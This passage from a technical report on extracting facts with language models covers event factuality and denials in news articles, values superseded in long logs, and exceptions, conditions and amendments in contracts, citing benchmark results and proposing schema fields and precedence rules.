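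| Possible | 274 | 66.06% | 848 | 62.15% |
| All, including two rare classes | 1,727 | 25.64% | 4,649 | 37.84% |

The pattern makes sense because a journalist who reports that a missile test succeeded has little reason to mention that it might have failed, but a journalist who reports a denial usually has to explain what someone else claimed.

Among the English articles without a conflict, 80% affirm the event, so an extractor that always answered "yes" would usually be right about them. Among the 443 English articles with a conflict, only 128 (29%) affirm it, and among the Chinese articles with a conflict, 19% do. A developer who can check only some articles closely should therefore start with those in which an extractor finds different answers in different sentences.

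These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary news, because Qian and colleagues looked for events whose mentions had different labels. They also took most of the English articles from one newspaper, *China Daily*. The link between conflict and denial is more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact percentages.

Most other corpora contain far fewer denials. Liu, Xia and colleagues compared five of them and found that only 2.0% to 4.4% of the labelled events were denied. A model can therefore score well overall while handling denials badly. For example, on *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the five with 112,276 events, GPT-4 had an F1 of 94.5 on affirmed events but only 42.6 on denied ones.

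Li and colleagues also asked the models which words determined their answer, such as "may" or "denied". On events that were denied or merely possible, GPT-4's F1 was 42.5 for the label but 19.5 for the words. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model would surely do better. But the gap is a reason to score the label and the words separately, since a model can give the right label and cite the wrong words.

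### Voting and weighing

Qian and colleagues compared voting with a neural network that processes the sentences together. In their voting systems, a classifier labels each mention, and the most frequent label becomes the answer for the article. Their own network uses attention, so it learns how much weight to give each sentence. In simplified terms, if it gave the two denials in the trade article weights of 0.35 each and the other three mentions 0.10 each, the denials would have 70% of the weight despite being a minority. The network combines numerical representations of the sentences rather than finished labels, so it can also account for how the sentences relate to each other.

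Cao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain Local-to-Global Networks for Document-Level Event Factuality Identification*, took the idea of weighing further. They argue that Mexican officials, as participants in the talks, can judge the outcome with more certainty than a journalist can. Their network estimates an uncertainty *v* for each feature of every sentence and mention, and multiplies the feature by

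weight = exp(−γ*v*)

where γ is a setting that the developer chooses. If γ is 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 2 gives a weight of 0.14. The network then passes the weighted information along a graph that links each mention to its sentence, each sentence to its neighbours, and all of them to a node for the whole article.

These are the F1 scores on DLEF. The overall figures are micro-averages over affirmed, denied and possible events.

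| System | English, overall | English, denied | Chinese, overall | Chinese, denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, then a vote | 68.4 | 58.2 | 67.7 | 62.4 |
| Neural network, then a vote | 78.1 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 72.7 |
| Neural network with attention across sentences | 81.8 | 73.9 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| The same, with noise added in training | 83.6 | 76.9 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Cao and colleagues' graph network | 88.7 | 84.9 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

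Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of voting, because the two networks differ mainly in how they combine sentences. The attention network scored about 4 points higher in English and 8 points higher in Chinese. The larger gain in Chinese is consistent with the larger share of conflicting articles in that language. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the voting rule, because the voting system also loses points when its classifier mislabels a mention.

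Cao and colleagues trained the graph network on labels for whole articles and didn't test whether it assigned less uncertainty to participants than to onlookers. Removing the uncertainty weights lowered its score by only 1.6 points in English and 1.2 in Chinese, so most of its advantage must come from other parts of the design, including BERT, a pretrained language model that the 2019 system did not have.

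Articles whose mentions had conflicting labels remained difficult. The best 2019 system scored 91.4 on English articles whose mentions all had the same label, but only 60.9 on conflicting articles. The graph network raised the score on conflicting articles to 75.5 and barely changed the other score. It was still wrong on roughly a quarter of the conflicting articles, which are the ones that need a whole-article method.

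People find the task easier. On the English articles, the two annotators' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.91 for whole articles and 0.81 for single mentions. Readers evidently don't judge an event's status by labelling each sentence and adding up the labels. Mention labels didn't help the network either. When Qian and colleagues trained it on article and mention labels together, its English score fell slightly, from 83.6 to 82.9.

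Later systems have tried to connect the two levels in other ways. *Incorporating Factuality Inference to Identify Document-level Event Factuality* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds an explicit step that infers the article's label from those of its sentences. *MRC and Transfer Learning Framework for Document-Level Event Factuality Identification* (2025) treats the task as reading comprehension and has the model pick out clue words, which a reviewer could then check.

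### Articles that are themselves false

In January 2025, Zhang, Qian and colleagues observed in *Trucidator* that a model that reads only one article will accept a fabricated one as true, so they built a system that compares articles on the same topic. To test it, they generated false versions of most of the articles in DLEF, some by swapping names and other details and others by having a language model rewrite the story. They reversed the label of each false version, so that an affirmed event became a denied one.

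Their system had a micro-averaged F1 of 89.8 in English and 92.4 in Chinese, compared with 85.7 and 91.8 for the graph network on the same data. These scores cannot be compared with those in the table above because the test articles and the meanings of the labels differ.

An example from Zhang, Qian and colleagues shows why their new labels do not suit a grounding check. A false article reports that the actor Matthew Perry died and "transcended mortal boundaries" because of a cosmic overdose. They give "denied" as the correct label, but nobody in the article denies that Perry died, and he did die. The label makes sense only as a judgment of the fanciful version of the story. A model trained on such labels might reject an accurately extracted value because it seemed implausible.

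Human readers had the same difficulty. When 15 people judged the events in 150 articles, they were correct on 94.7% of the genuine articles and 70.7% of the fabricated ones. Comparing articles is a good way to find out what happened, but an extractor only needs to record what one document affirms, denies or attributes. A developer who needs both what happened and what the document says should keep them in separate fields.

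### What to store for a quoted claim

Current tools for extracting quoted claims store some of the information needed. Fadda and colleagues have a language model record the speaker, the claim rewritten as a complete sentence, the type of quotation and the source sentence. The best of their six models, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 281 of the 367 claims and returned 86 that did not match, for an F1 of 76.6. Some of those 86 were the journalist's own statements, which the model had mistaken for someone else's claims.

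That score may be too high. The scoring program accepted a claim if its word embeddings were similar enough to those of the reference, and embeddings are bad at detecting negation. An extractor that dropped the "not" from "We will not surrender" might still have received credit.

Their schema also has no field for the journalist's own position. "The ministry said the bridge was intact" and "The ministry falsely said the bridge was intact" would produce the same speaker and the same claim. The word "falsely" would survive only in the source sentence, where a program that used the structured fields would never look. A quoted claim therefore needs at least three things in its record: the value, the speaker, and the author's own commitment to it. The speaker's position needs a column too, because people are quoted denying things as well as affirming them:

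| Value | Speaker | Speaker's position | Author's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trurit is phasing out legacy routers | Trurit Inc. | Affirmed | Unknown |
| US–Mexico agreement before December 2017 | Politico.com | Affirmed | Unknown |
| US–Mexico agreement before December 2017 | Guajardo | Denied | Unknown |
| The bridge was intact | The ministry | Affirmed | Denied |

A date for each statement would also let a program determine that Guajardo's denial came after his remark that the two sides might agree within hours.

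As with clinical findings, the extra columns let the support check test a statement closer to what the source says. The sentence about Guajardo entails that he denied any plan to reach an agreement, but not that there will be no agreement. The check can approve the first statement without assessing whether his denial is true.

The designer can then write down whom to believe as a precedence rule for the field, and a reviewer can question it. For "products that the company is discontinuing", the designer might accept the company's own statements. For the trade agreement, they could rank participants above the media and use each participant's latest statement, which would give the same answer as DLEF's annotators. That answer could still be wrong, because a minister in the middle of a negotiation has good reason to appear willing to wait. Guajardo also told reporters that Mexico would not sacrifice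 the quality of an agreement to save time.

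## Overwritten values in long records

A rule such as "use each participant's latest statement" works only if the model can tell which statement is the latest. A news article has a handful of candidates, but a patient's chart or a project log may state the same quantity dozens of times, with each entry replacing the one before it. Unlike in news articles, the entries are usually in chronological order, so the last mention is normally the right one. But all the earlier values are superseded, and each was stated without an "if" or a "not".

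Psychologists use the term proactive interference when old information makes newer information harder to recall, as when someone changes a password and keeps typing the old one. In retroactive interference, the new password makes the old one hard to remember. Researchers have adapted memory experiments on both effects to language models.

### Up to 400 values for each of 46 keys

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long stream of key-value pairs, where each key names something to keep track of. The main experiment used 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "tools", and gave each between 3 and 400 successive values. A program mixed the keys at random but never updated the same key twice in a row. The prompt listed the keys, then presented the stream, and ended with a request for the current value of each key.

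This invented stream has three keys with three values each:

> bed: 12; dose: 5 mg; diet: liquid; bed: 7; diet: soft; bed: 3; dose: 20 mg; diet: normal; dose: 10 mg

The right answers are bed 3, a dose of 10 mg and a normal diet. Copying the last three entries would not work, because the patient's final bed comes earlier. A presence check accepts any of the three values for each key, so it would pass 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sets of answers, only one of which is right. With 400 values for each of 46 keys, the full experiment has 18,400 key-value pairs, of which only 46 are current.

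Accuracy fell in a roughly log-linear way. If *n* is the number of values per key, then

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* × log₂(*n*)

where *a* and *b* differ between models and *b* is the number of percentage points lost with each doubling. Going from 3 values to 6 therefore costs about as much as going from 200 to 400. Larger models declined more slowly. All but one of the medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy and ended at 0% with 400 values per key, while the largest models still did fairly well.

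More values also make the input longer, which alone might have caused the decline. Wang and Sun therefore kept the stream at a fixed length and changed only how many of the 46 keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when it had to report two keys, but less than 5% when it had to report all 46. Length alone can't explain that difference. However, the number of overwritten values also stayed the same, so this control mainly shows the effect of asking for many values at once. That effect is a reason for developers with large schemas to request a few fields per call.

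Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, came closer to isolating the effect of overwriting. When they asked for the current value of a single key that had 256 old values, GPT-4o answered correctly in only 4 of 36 cases. In a control with the same number of words, they assigned the old values to other records, and GPT-4o got all 36 right.

When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped to almost zero, instead of declining gradually as it had with random order. The threshold differed between models. A developer who tested an extractor only on records below the threshold would have no warning of the drop.

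Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a key, but at 100 values per key it improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. They got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant answered, and the user announced a new set of updates. With this addition, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values per key as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. But this is safe only if every key receives a new value afterwards, and a program that knew this could delete the earlier text instead.

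### Asking for the first value or the latest

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used a similar stream to compare the two kinds of interference. They gave 39 models the same input and asked for either the first value of each of 46 keys or the latest. With 3 values per key, the models averaged 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. People in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older information.

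The averages hide large differences. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's results at six levels, from 3 to 300 values per key, into one score for each question. These are some of the scores as percentages of the maximum:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 95% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83% | 30% |
| o1 | 99% | 12% |
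| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 67% | 1% |

Model size explained only 6% of the variation in scores on the latest value, so choosing a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. The six reasoning models in the study, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, averaged 95% of the maximum on the first value, compared with 80% for the other models. On the latest value, they averaged only 29%, compared with 48% for the others.

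The scores are weak evidence for Chattaraj and Raj's conclusion that reasoning models may be a poor choice for tracking information that changes. o1's score on the latest value is what a model would get if it answered perfectly at 3 values per key and got nothing right at 10 or more. Yet it found every first value in a stream of 13,800 pairs. A technical problem, such as running out of space for the answer, seems at least as likely an explanation as sudden confusion.

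### Wrong values that pass a presence check

Chattaraj and Raj also classified 9,753 errors on the latest value, including some from 15 models that had not completed every level:

| What the model returned | Share of errors | Result of a presence check |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier value of the same key | 56.1% | Passes |
| A value of another key | 0.7% | Passes |
| A value close to the right one but not exact | 0.7% | Depends on the tolerance |
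| A value that was not in the input | 0.2% | Fails |
| Nothing | 42.5% | No value to check |

The models returned a wrong value in 57.7% of these errors, and in 56.8% of all the errors that wrong value appeared in the input. Checking whether the exact value appears in the input would therefore accept about 98% of the wrong values (56.8/57.7), or roughly 5,540, and reject about 90.

A stricter check that required the key and the value to appear together would also stop values that belonged to another key, but 97% of the wrong values would still pass. Like the old renewal date in the service agreement, they would also pass a support check that read only the quoted entry. The models' wording is little help in catching them either. Chattaraj and Raj found that more than 97% of the wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

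The 98% figure is the share of wrong values that pass a presence check, not the model's error rate, and it depends on the test. Wang and Sun found that models invented values more often once the number of updates became very high, and a presence check would catch those values. Guo and colleagues' results are closer to those in the table. Of 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the right key and the other two were values of other keys, so all 333 would pass.

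Researchers still rely on presence checks for records of this kind. In *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a planned study of prostate scans, a model will extract data from clinical documents, and a program will discard any value whose quotation it cannot find. If a letter repeats an old test result, the program will accept it just as it would the new one. The study will also compare the extracted data with human annotations, which could reveal such errors.

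### How old values win

Guo and colleagues found that models can return an old value while their internal state still contains the current one. They trained a simple classifier to predict the current value from the internal states of two small open models. When the models returned an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 82% to 85%.

Their explanation involves how a model divides its attention between the old values and the current one. In a simplified model, the probability of copying a value equals its share of the attention. Suppose there are *k* old values with equal attention scores, and the current value's score is higher by *d*. The current value's share is then

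share = e^*d* / (e^*d* + *k*)

If *d* is 3, the current value gets 91% of the attention when there are 2 old values, 50% when there are 20, and 7% when there are 256. Its margin over any single old value is the same each time, but enough old values together outweigh it. The middle of this curve is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *k*, much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured. A real model has many layers and can do better or worse than this.

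The studies had different results on which old value a model tends to return. Chattaraj and Raj found that with 3 values per key, the wrong answers came mostly from early in the stream. In Guo and colleagues' tests, models more often returned the later old values, and in all seven of its errors with 64 old values, GPT-4o returned one of the two most recent. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a wrong value will come from the start of a record.

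One possible solution is to change the model itself. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, added a component that learns to reduce attention to superseded entries. The modified model reached 97.0% accuracy after ten updates, while the unmodified model and four other methods stayed below 18%. However, the model had only 793,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than even a small commercial one.

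### Records with only a few revisions

Most documents don't revise a term hundreds of times. An example in *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) is more typical: a company schedules a product launch for 15 March, moves it to 1 April, then settles on 20 March. With three values per key, Chattaraj and Raj's models, some of them very small, averaged 94% even though they had to report 46 keys at once.

A single key is easier still. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, found that Qwen2.5-7B got at least 96% right with up to 32 values and 81% with 64. Compressing the model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to save memory, lowered its accuracy with 64 values to 68%. Another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, was right only 62% of the time with eight values, even uncompressed.

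Even a few old values can cause errors. Guo and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-7B return an old value when there were only two in 20 to 80 lines of text. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated one made two Qwen models less accurate, and every answer that changed from right to wrong changed to the outdated value. Those outdated values often matched information the models had learned in training, which would rarely be true of a contract fee or a patient's dose.

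Long records also create a problem before the model reads anything. If a record doesn't fit into one prompt, a program usually searches it for relevant passages, and the search may return an outdated one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 892 facts from Wikidata that had changed over time, such as a cyclist's team. Although the facts had only 2.1 values each on average, a search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the test questions, because the old and new statements match the question about equally well.

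Sorting the top results by date put the current statement first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%, but the old statements remained in the text the model received. Murshed compared two systems that ranked the same statement first for each question, only one of which had deleted the old versions. When the statements carried no dates, deleting the old versions raised the accuracy of two models by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points. A developer should therefore remove superseded passages or at least show the model the date of each one.

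Similar errors occur with real records. The US Treasury publishes preliminary figures in its bulletins and revises them in later issues. According to *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), AI agents searching these bulletins often stopped at the first plausible number, even when asked for the most recently published one. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a model summarising patients' notes sometimes attributed earlier test results to the current visit. Adding worked examples to the prompt made this error less common but did not eliminate it.

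### Dates, labels and a short script

The streams in these experiments are also less informative than most documents. They give no dates or reasons for a change, whereas a contract amendment often names the clause it replaces. Such signals improve accuracy. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) removed a marker of outdated facts from an earlier test, and accuracy fell by up to 14 percentage points. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, a dialogue repeated an old preference shortly before the question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 98.5% when the repeated preference was explicitly described as no longer current. Results from unlabelled lists therefore probably overstate the errors to expect in well-labelled records.

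A more basic objection is that nobody needs a language model for this task. A script can read the stream from start to finish and run one instruction for each pair:

`latest[key] = value`

Each new value overwrites the old one, so the script's answers are all correct however long the stream is. A developer should use such a script for a log with a fixed format.

Prose is harder because the writer may refer to the same thing in different words. Murshed measured this effect by storing one statement per fact and replacing it when a new version arrived. A program that recognised people and places by their exact full names ranked the current statement first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9%. Approximate name matching raised it to 71.4%, or 83.1% when the matching was also applied to the question.

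This suggests using a language model to identify what each passage is about and record its value and date, and then a script to apply the precedence rule. Keeping the old values, marked as superseded, also makes it possible to answer historical questions and undo a wrong match.

Another approach is to process a record in batches. A prompt in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) gives the model its existing answers and a batch of newer notes. It tells the model to prioritize recent notes and to change an answer only if the new notes give clear evidence. The model doesn't have to choose among all the old values at once, but a mistake in an early batch can survive if no later note contradicts it.

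Models can also lose updates when they maintain such a summary themselves. *Supersede* (2026) reports that models that maintained their own limited memory became significantly less accurate on facts that had changed. Neither a larger model nor a larger memory solved this, but training with a reward that took supersession into account did. A reward that checked only whether a value was present could not have done this, because it would score the old and new values equally.

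### Newer models and more complex logs

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and nobody appears to have published results from either 46-key test on the strongest models of late 2026. The dataset page for Wang and Sun's test, *PI-LLM Bench*, lists GPT-5 and Grok-4 among the models that fail it. The best evidence on newer models comes from Guo and colleagues, who asked about one key at a time. With 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in all 36 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34, and GPT-4o in 4.

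All three newer models used reasoning, so these results are also evidence against the idea that reasoning makes a model worse at finding the latest value. But GPT-5 had scored only 53% of the maximum in Chattaraj and Raj's test. The difference may be due to the number of keys or to different reasoning settings.

Newer models still often fail when no entry states the current value. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 slots. Some operations were cancelled or applied only to a test environment, and the model had to work out what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 cases correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both got all 40 right when they received a list of the final contents instead.

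In nine of Opus 4.8's failures, the response reached the output limit before giving an answer. In the other 13, the model named an item that had been in the slot earlier. In one of these, it correctly traced the item's movements back through 210 steps, then misread one operation. Since the log's opening list names every item, a check that the answer appears in the log would pass all 13 wrong answers.

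These logs are artificial too, and a script could solve them. Guo and colleagues note that their results don't estimate how often AI agents fail in practice. *OfficeQA Pro* uses real records and calls missed revisions a common failure, but gives no rate. It is therefore unknown how often a late-2026 model returns a superseded value from a real record with many revisions.

In a smaller test, Guo and colleagues made some operations take effect only if a later line confirmed them. Opus 4.8 was right in 12 of 17 cases, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect appeared in the log where it happened. The difference could be due to chance, but the task resembles reading a contract whose amendment takes effect only after someone approves it.

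## Contract terms under conditions, amendments and drafts

Contracts rarely revise a term hundreds of times, so old values seldom become numerous enough to obscure the current one, as they can in a long log. Contracts are hard because one clause can state a term plainly while another limits, overrides or postpones it. The outcome can also depend on a fact outside the document, such as the date a sale closes.

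### Prices with conditions and prohibitions with exceptions

These clauses belong to an invented sale agreement:

> 3\. The price is €480,000 if closing takes place by 30 June 2026, and €510,000 if it takes place later.
>
> 7\. The Seller shall not disclose the price to anyone.
>
> 15\. Clause 7 does not prevent disclosure to the Seller's lenders.

Both figures in clause 3 are conditional, like the fee for weekend support in the service agreement. Which one is the price depends on the closing date, and the rest of the agreement doesn't give that date because the parties signed before anyone knew it. A schema can store both figures with their conditions, and a program can choose between them once the closing date is known.

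Clause 7 is harder to catch because it contains no "if" or "unless". Suppose a field records whether the Seller may tell its lenders the price, and an extractor returns "no" and quotes the whole of clause 7. That answer also passes a support check, because clause 7 entails it when read alone. The right answer is "yes", because clause 15, which may be several pages away, permits this.

Koreeda and Manning (2021) call this pattern negation by exception in *ContractNLI*. They collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and had annotators compare each one with 17 fixed statements, for example that the recipient may share confidential information with employees. The annotators marked each statement as entailed by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned. They also marked the evidence, always as complete sentences or list items, so that a lawyer could understand it without the surrounding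 text.

Koreeda and Manning examined 61 contracts for this pattern. In 12% of the contract-statement pairs, an exception appeared in the same sentence or list item as the rule. In 7%, the exception was elsewhere in the contract, and 44% of the contracts had at least one such pair.

They then measured how exceptions affected their own model, a tuned encoder. For each statement, either "entailed" or "contradicted" was the more common answer across the contracts, so they scored the common and the rare answers separately:

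| Pairs | Accuracy, common answer | Accuracy, rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| No exception in the same passage | 91% | 77% |
| Exception in the same passage | 92% | 40% |
| No exception elsewhere | 98% | 72% |
| Exception elsewhere in the contract | 90% | 0% |

The model seems to have learned what non-disclosure agreements usually provide and missed the exceptions that made a contract unusual. However, the last figure is based on very few cases. Pairing 61 contracts with 17 statements gives 1,037 pairs. Seven percent of these is about 73, and the rare answer was correct in only 6% of those 73, or about four.

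Some of the errors came from failing to find the right passages. When Koreeda and Manning supplied the correct evidence and asked only whether it entailed or contradicted the statement, F1 on contradictions rose from 0.49 to between 0.62 and 0.66, depending on model size.

### Newer models on exceptions

These results are now five years old. *Enhancing Contract Negotiations with LLM-Based Legal Document Comparison* (Narendra, Shetty and Ratnaparkhi, 2024) reports an F1 of 0.70 on contradictions for GPT-4 on the same contracts. The paper compares this with 0.39 for the older model, but that model had three possible answers to choose from and GPT-4 had only two. The older model's 0.49 on the two-answer version is a fairer comparison. GPT-4 was still clearly better at recognising contradictions, though nobody reported its score on exceptions alone.

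Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *COMPACT*, built a test in which every scenario depends on several clauses. GPT-4o broke 633 contracts into clauses and linked them by type. An "exceptions" link, for example, joins a carve-out to the rule it modifies. GPT-4o then wrote 4,700 short business scenarios from groups of linked clauses, and the model being tested had to decide whether each scenario complied with the clauses, violated them or fell outside them. Many scenarios are deliberately misleading, such as a clear breach with a reasonable-sounding excuse.

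Five open models scored between 34.5% and 56.8%, where guessing would give about 33%. After training on similar scenarios, they scored between 73.9% and 78.9%. Singh and colleagues describe the first scores as a challenge for state-of-the-art models, but the models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The training may have taught them the style of the scenarios as well as the reasoning. On the non-disclosure agreements from 2021, the best of the five improved only from 62.5% to 64.2%, and another got worse.

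In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested stronger models on exceptions to exceptions. An invented insurance clause shows the structure: "The insurer does not pay for damage from a design defect, unless the damage spreads to sound parts of the building, unless the owner knew of the defect." If the damage has spread and the owner didn't know of the defect, the insurer pays. If the owner knew, the second "unless" cancels the first, and the insurer doesn't pay.

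In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly judged 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In all seven errors, it denied something the rules allowed. Simpson and colleagues ran those seven cases ten more times each, and the model got all 70 wrong, so the errors were not random. A month later, it failed only about one case in 68. Over the same month, GPT-5.4 went from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance cases, though neither model's name or version number had changed.

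By spring 2026, strong models could apply nested exceptions almost perfectly when given the relevant rules and facts. An extractor must also find the exception in a long contract, which these tests did not measure. The unannounced improvement also matters to anyone who relies on an accuracy figure, because a model could get worse without notice too. Running the model on a small set of contracts with known answers every week or so would reveal such a change.

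Simpson and colleagues also prompted the model to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful denials fell from seven to four, but the model now granted 20 exemptions that did not apply, and its accuracy dropped to 64.7%. The instruction to distrust templated denials in clinical notes had a similar side effect. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as an alternative to language models, so they have an interest in showing that models are unreliable. The engine's perfect score is unsurprising because the expected answers follow from the same formal rules it executes.

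The most common kind of contract benchmark tests whether a model can find a clause, which is useful to a lawyer who will then read it. It doesn't test whether the model recognizes exceptions or knows that a term is conditional or no longer in force. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, asked 19 models to find the clauses that answer questions such as "What is the renewal term?" An answer counted as right if it covered the whole passage that annotators had marked. The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an F1 of 0.644.

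### How a contract ranks its own passages

Contracts have several standard devices for settling which passage prevails. The wording in this table is invented but typical:

| Device | Example | What prevails |
|---|---|---|
| "Notwithstanding" | Notwithstanding clause 4, the fee for August is €1,000. | This clause, over clause 4 |
| "Subject to" | Subject to clause 10, the fee is €2,000 a month. | Clause 10, over this clause |
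| Order-of-precedence clause | If the documents conflict, the order form prevails over the general terms. | The order form |
| Delete-and-replace amendment | Clause 4 is deleted and replaced with the following text. | The new clause 4 |
| Restated agreement | This agreement amends and restates the agreement of 1 March 2025. | The new agreement as a whole |

"Notwithstanding" and "subject to" appear in the same position and both refer to another clause, but "notwithstanding" overrides that clause while "subject to" yields to it. A program that only detects the reference therefore can't tell which clause prevails. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to list every reference from one clause to another, with "subject to Clause 10" as an example. A developer could extend the prompt to ask which of the two clauses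 prevails.

An order-of-precedence clause applies only where the documents conflict. If the order form sets the monthly fee but does not mention late payment, a late-payment charge in the general terms still applies. A program that discarded the general terms because they rank lower would miss that charge.

Delete-and-replace amendments and restated agreements differ in how they treat terms that the new text omits. An amendment that replaces clause 4 leaves clause 9 as it was. A restated agreement normally replaces the whole of the old one, so a discount that appeared only in the old version no longer applies. If the newest document contains no discount, an extractor has to identify which kind of document it is before looking for one in the older document.

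Sometimes a contract doesn't specify which of two conflicting clauses prevails, or it gives both priority "notwithstanding anything to the contrary". A program can't settle these conflicts by rule and should send them to a lawyer, but it has to detect them first. For *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) produced more than 7,500 contracts with planted flaws, including passages that directly contradict each other. They gave four models the altered and original contracts and asked whether each one contained any discrepancy.

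On commercial contracts with direct contradictions, accuracy ranged from 34.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 53.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where guessing would give about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 90% of the altered contracts, but it answered yes for almost every contract, including the originals. Real contracts often contain inconsistencies, so some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct. The question was also very broad, and the models were small or cheap models from 2024 and 2025. A narrower question, such as "Does any other passage set a different monthly fee?", would probably work better, and an extraction schema already supplies the field to ask about.

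### Defaults and negotiated terms in credit support annexes

Banks that trade derivatives with each other often sign a credit support annex, which governs the collateral they exchange. Much of the annex is standard text from ISDA, the industry's trade association. The parties enter their own terms in Paragraph 13, and the standard text defers to them. For instance, Paragraph 12 of the 2016 version defines the minimum transfer amount, below which no collateral changes hands, as the amount in Paragraph 13 or, "if no amount is specified, zero".

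Suppose Paragraph 13 gives $5,000,000. An extractor that stopped at Paragraph 12 could return zero and quote a real definition as evidence, but zero is a default that applies only if the parties left the amount blank. To verify a zero, a check would have to read Paragraph 13 and find no amount there, much as a check on a denied symptom has to search the rest of the clinical note.

*Benchmarking Generative AI for CSA Clause Extraction and CDM Representation* (ISDA, May 2025) reports how well eight language models extracted five kinds of terms from 60 annexes. Every model received a description of the output format, and in one version of the test the prompt also explained how the terms usually appear in an annex and gave examples. All eight models did better with this information than any of them did without it, often reaching 90% accuracy or more.

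Currencies and rounding rules were the easiest to extract. Models had more trouble with the minimum transfer amount and the threshold, which is the exposure a party will accept before it demands collateral. Without the extra information, they often confused the two. Both amounts appear in the annex, so a presence check would accept either one in either field. ISDA found that models rarely invented values and that their main problem was picking the wrong clause.

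Thresholds can also depend on conditions. An annex might set a party's threshold at $20 million but reduce it to zero if the party's credit rating falls below a certain grade, with the rating rule in another section. According to ISDA, larger models were much better at connecting such passages, while smaller ones typically extracted the basic threshold and ignored the condition. The study gives no error rate for conditional thresholds, and its newest model dates from February 2025, so it can't be used to estimate how common this error is today.

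The study's own examples show how easily a condition gets lost. One clause rounds both deliveries and returns of collateral down to a multiple of $10,000, but the structured version beside it records deliveries as rounded up. Deliveries are usually rounded up, so perhaps whoever wrote the example filled it in from habit. As a safeguard, ISDA's prompt requires the model to copy the complete provision into a free-text field called "other" if a rounding rule is unusual or conditional. This keeps the condition attached to the value, but other software can't easily calculate with the field.

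The prompt's example of this safeguard is also incomplete. The clause has one sentence on deliveries and another on returns, which includes an exception. The sample output includes only the second sentence, so a model that imitated it would omit the ordinary terms of a clause and keep the unusual ones.

### One fee on three dates

Amendments add the question of when a change takes effect. Here an invented agreement changes its fee twice:

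> **Agreement, signed 10 January 2026.** 4. From 1 February 2026, the fee is €2,000 a month.
>
> **First amendment, signed 15 May 2026.** From 1 June 2026, the fee in clause 4 is €2,300 a month.
>
> **Second amendment, signed 20 September 2026.** From 1 January 2027, the fee in clause 4 is €2,600 a month. Until then, it remains €2,300 a month.

The table compares the fee in force on three dates with the results of two simple rules, each applied to the complete file:

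| Date | Fee in force | Last fee mentioned | New fee in the latest signed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | €2,000 | €2,300 | €2,600 |
| 1 October 2026 | €2,300 | €2,300 | €2,600 |
| 1 February 2027 | €2,600 | €2,300 | €2,600 |

Each rule is right on only one of the three dates. The last mention is right in October only because the second amendment ends by repeating the old fee. Without that sentence, it would be right in February instead of October.

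The signature rule works better if the program ignores amendments the parties had not yet signed on the date in question. For April, that leaves only the original agreement, which gives the correct fee of €2,000. But it doesn't help for October, when the parties had already signed an increase that had not yet taken effect.

A better rule is to discard every version that takes effect after the date in question, then use the remaining version with the latest effective date. For 1 October 2026, the versions starting on 1 February and 1 June qualify, and the later one gives €2,300.

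Signing dates still matter in some cases. If the parties signed a third amendment in December 2026 that cancelled the January increase, the program would have to remove the €2,600 version before applying the rule. If two amendments set different fees starting on the same day, the one signed later would normally prevail.

None of this works if the field is just called "fee". The schema has to specify a date or define "current" as the day the program runs. In the second case, the stored answer will become wrong on 1 January 2027 even if the documents don't change.

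### Merging amendments into one text

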